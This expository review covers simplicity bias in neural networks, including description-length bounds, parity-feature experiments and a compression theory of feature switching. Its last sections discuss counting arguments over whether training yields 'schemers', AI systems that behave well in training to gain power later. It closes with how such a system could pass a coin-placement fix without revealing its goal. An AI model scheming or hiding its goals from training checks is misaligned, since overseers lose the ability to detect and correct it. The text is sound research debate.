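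Description length and frequency can also conflict. A very short program can compute the function that returns 1 when a 16-bit string has an odd number of ones, but no function has a higher frequency, because flipping any bit of any string changes the answer. Another function returns the first bit of a 16-bit string, except on 20 randomly chosen strings, where it returns the opposite. Flipping a random bit changes its answer only about 6% of the time, but its program has to list the exceptions, which takes about 260 bits.

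Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, measure simplicity by how much a network's output bends as its input moves in a straight line from one data point to another. They write the output along this line as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree. The effective degree is the sum of these degrees, each multiplied by the size of its polynomial's coefficient. For example, coefficients of 1 at degree 1 and 0.5 at degree 6 give an effective degree of 1 + 3 = 4.

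In one study of 18-layer ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with 27 combinations of settings, networks with a higher effective degree tended to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy, but networks with a larger weight norm tended to have a smaller one. The networks with the smallest gaps were therefore among the simplest as measured by effective degree and among the most complex as measured by weight norm.

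Penalising effective degree during training raised the test accuracy of a small vision transformer from 87.8% to 90.8%. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the training and measuring the result. The penalty is applied to blends of training images, but training on blended images and labels without the penalty reached only 88.8%.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists further definitions of simplicity, such as the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary and how easily a linear classifier can read a feature from an untrained network. Paren expects these to be highly correlated except on specially constructed functions. That may be true of definitions that describe the function, but the ResNet results show it is not true of the weight norm.

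### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem supports the claim that simple functions predict well. Classical theory links generalisation to the simplicity of a model class, meaning its low capacity, but the functions in such a class can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose we choose ten functions before seeing any data. Whether they are straight lines or tables filled in by coin flips, with 1,000 examples there is at least a 95% chance that every function's training error is within 5.5 percentage points of its true error.

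Researchers explaining deep learning instead start from a class of functions that can fit almost any data, and point to a property of the one function that training selects. They call a low norm or a short description "simplicity" and invoke Occam's razor. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, this word then replaces the justification that a theorem used to provide, and hides a substantive assumption about which functions are likely to be right. Simplicity also depends on the language used to describe the function. The function with 20 exceptions would be extremely simple in a programming language that had a one-letter command for it.

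Classical theory also needs an assumption about the target, since a small class is useful only if it contains a good function. If it does not, the training error will be high and we will notice. But a very large class can fit the training data perfectly even when the assumption about the target is wrong, so we cannot detect the problem from the training error.

### What description-length bounds assume

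There are, however, theorems about individual functions. Wilson relies on PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's true error using a distribution chosen before seeing the data, and on a simpler relative. For n independent examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function h in a countable class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)].

P can be any probability distribution over functions, as long as we fix it before seeing the data. If a code fixed in advance describes h in C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69C plus a small correction. This bound, unlike the one for guess-and-check, applies however we found h, including by gradient descent.

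With 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and no training errors, the bound on a classifier's true error is about 17% if we can compress the classifier to 500 bytes, and about 53% if we can compress it to 5,000 bytes. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% that Lotfi and colleagues obtained with a more refined method for a CIFAR-10 network with millions of parameters.

As with the guess-and-check bound, random labels make this bound useless, and wrong labels raise it. If 15% of the 50,000 labels are wrong at random, it takes about 54,000 bits to specify which labels are wrong and what they are. That alone puts the bound at 61%, so the bound does not explain why networks can fit such errors and still predict fairly well.

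Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that these bounds apply to individual models, but reply that the bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen distribution P. Any P gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes it loose. Mingard and colleagues likewise say that the bound is tighter when the learner's bias aligns with the data.

Both sides are partly right. The compressed size of a trained network can be measured, so the bound can limit that network's error on new data without assuming that the target is simple. But the bound does not explain why a compressible network could fit the data. Wilson cites Goldblum and colleagues, who argue that real-world data tend to have low complexity, and Lotfi and colleagues appeal to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues want a defence of this assumption.

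The theorem's guarantee also depends on the length of a function's description, not on whether the function seems simple to us. If we swap the code words of a straight line and a table of coin flips, the table gets the better guarantee. Short descriptions help because few functions can have one. At most 2^4,001 functions have descriptions of 4,000 bits or less, so one that predicts badly is unlikely to fit 50,000 labels by chance.

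Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify the assumption. They find the claim that the world is simple too strong and too general to explain much. People may also create some of the simplicity when they collect and organise data. Alternatively, the assumption may hold only in particular fields. Batterman and Woodward, for example, attribute success on photographs to specific statistical regularities in natural images. This last proposal is the easiest to test, because it implies that the same preference should do badly on other kinds of data.

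### When simple features crowd out better ones

Teney and colleagues argued in 2025 that the preference for simple functions does not help with every task. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Teney's group traces this preference to ReLU units and finds it close to ideal for classifying images but inadequate for some other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Paren says the group also designed units that bias networks towards complex functions.

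According to Paren's summary, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that a network can rely entirely on the simplest feature, even when that feature predicts the label less well than a more complex one. This can reduce accuracy, and it also makes networks more vulnerable when the inputs change. Combining several networks or training on deliberately perturbed inputs did not reliably solve the problem.

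Paren's own experiments use artificial features whose difficulty and reliability can be set separately. Each feature is a string of d bits, about half of which matter. Its value depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd, and the network must learn which bits matter. For d = 16, there are 12,870 possible sets of bits. A small transformer and a fully connected network both learned the rule from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, and then classified new strings perfectly. Many other functions fit the same examples, so the networks' biases helped them find the correct rule here.

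These biases do not follow description length closely. Going from 16 input bits to 22 adds only about 6 bits to the description of which inputs count, yet the fully connected network needed ten times as many examples. Frequency and degree fit this result better, because both rise with the number of inputs that count.

To study competition between features, Paren combined five weak features with a strong one. Each weak feature had 2, 4 or 6 bits and agreed with the label 60% of the time, while the strong feature had up to 14 bits and always agreed. If the weak features err independently, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time, so good predictions require the strong feature. With 8,000 examples, both networks struggled to use the strong feature once it had 10 bits, or 14 if the weak features had only 2 bits each, although both had learned a 16-bit feature when it was the only one.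 But the weak features also added as many as 30 inputs, which would make the strong feature harder to find even if they carried no information.

When every batch contained new examples, so that memorising was impossible, the fully connected network improved but the transformer often did worse. Slow training may be part of the reason. For one 18-bit feature and a fixed number of training steps, the transformer's test accuracy was 75.7% with 8,000 examples and 50.1% with 80,000, where it also failed to fit the training data. Training for ten times as many steps raised test accuracy with 80,000 examples to 100%. The two networks also differed in size, learning rate and regularisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

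Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network should abandon a simple feature for a more predictive one. They treat learning as compressing the labels of N examples, with

total cost = L + N·c,

where L is the number of bits needed to describe a rule and c is the average number of bits needed to encode a label once we know the rule. Suppose one rule uses colour and has L = 100 and c = 0.5, while another uses shape and has L = 2,000 and c = 0.1. Colour is cheaper up to 4,750 examples, and shape is cheaper after that. If a third rule has L = 10,000 and c = 0.02, it becomes the cheapest above 100,000 examples.

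A test of the theory used images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The images came from several artificial environments. Colour was an easy but unreliable clue, because its relation to the label changed between environments. A column of pixels at the edge of each image held a watermark from a set specific to that environment. A network that memorised the watermarks could predict labels better, but only in environments it had seen.

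Marty and colleagues estimated L for each feature by shuffling all the others and measuring how much extra loss a network accumulated on new examples before it had learned that feature. They then predicted the dataset size at which a network would switch from one feature to another when both were available. Across their settings, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976, although the real networks switched gradually.

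L measures how quickly the same kind of network learns a feature, so this result does not independently explain why networks learn simple features first. But it shows that measurements of single features can predict which one a network will use when several compete. In one experiment, networks switched from colour to shape when given more data, so the preference for simplicity did harm by favouring colour. In another, more data moved networks from shape to watermarks, and the preference helped by delaying the use of watermarks.

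### Counting arguments about the goals of AI systems

Similar reasoning appears in a dispute over whether training could give an AI system goals that its developers did not intend. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses "schemers", systems that behave well in training as a way to gain power later. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) quotes and criticises his counting argument. According to this argument, a system that is not a schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would serve it. "More" schemers therefore earn high reward, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

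Carlsmith found a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have reason to think training avoids it. He called this argument "not especially principled". He also discussed the argument that training might favour schemers because their goals can be very simple.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same counting would imply that neural networks fail to generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function picked uniformly from all those that fit the 992 problems would get about 0.005% of the others right, yet trained networks do generalise. Networks can also learn functions that generalise badly. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data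 and fail on held-out data, and these networks had less than 53% test accuracy on a two-class task, compared with 98.5% after ordinary training.

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we know no reason to favour one. Its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. The guess-and-check experiments showed that treating all weights that fit the training data as equally likely gives much better predictions than treating all functions that fit the data as equally likely.

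They also parody the simplicity argument by arguing that a network that overfits is simpler than one that generalises, because it can return a constant outside the training set. This parody is weaker, because such a function still has to store the 992 answers, which takes about 14,000 bits, while a program for addition is short.

Several comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* defend counting the settings of a program's memory instead of the functions it can compute. If a program has 100 bits of memory and a function needs only 20 of them, the other 80 can take any values, so 2^80 settings compute that function. Only 2^40 settings compute a function that needs 60 bits. Counting settings therefore favours simple functions and correctly predicts generalisation. Defenders of the counting argument say that most simple goals compatible with good performance in training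 would still not be the ones we want.

Another participant asked what the counting adds once simplicity determines the weights. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is near 0.6. So the weighted argument needs a measure of which goals are simple for a neural network, and the choice of measure could change the answer. According to one reply, deception looks less likely if the measure includes computing time as well as program length, because a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the false story it tells.

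The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of the argument: if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. For image classifiers, inductive bias is a strong reason to expect generalisation, and performance on held-out images confirms it. The evidence therefore refutes uniform counting over functions as a general way to predict what training produces, but not the weighted version, which also predicts that classifiers generalise.

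It also does not establish Belrose and Pope's own conclusion that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, because rejecting an argument for scheming does not by itself make scheming unlikely. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change slowly with their inputs, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly in response to a subtle cue. But Paren's networks learned rules in which changing a single bit can reverse the answer, so this bias makes abrupt functions harder to learn without ruling them out. Researchers have also measured the bias mostly on small networks and images, and it is unclear how to apply those measurements to goals.

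The larger difficulty is that these experiments measure accuracy on new inputs from the same source as the training data, where a schemer would also do well. Even networks that differ only in their random seed can behave alike on such inputs and differently on others. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), an agent learned to play a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, and test levels with the coin in the usual place would not have revealed this. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, because going right no longer always earned the reward. A schemer that understood its situation would go for the coin in those episodes too, so moving the coin would neither reveal its goal nor remove it.
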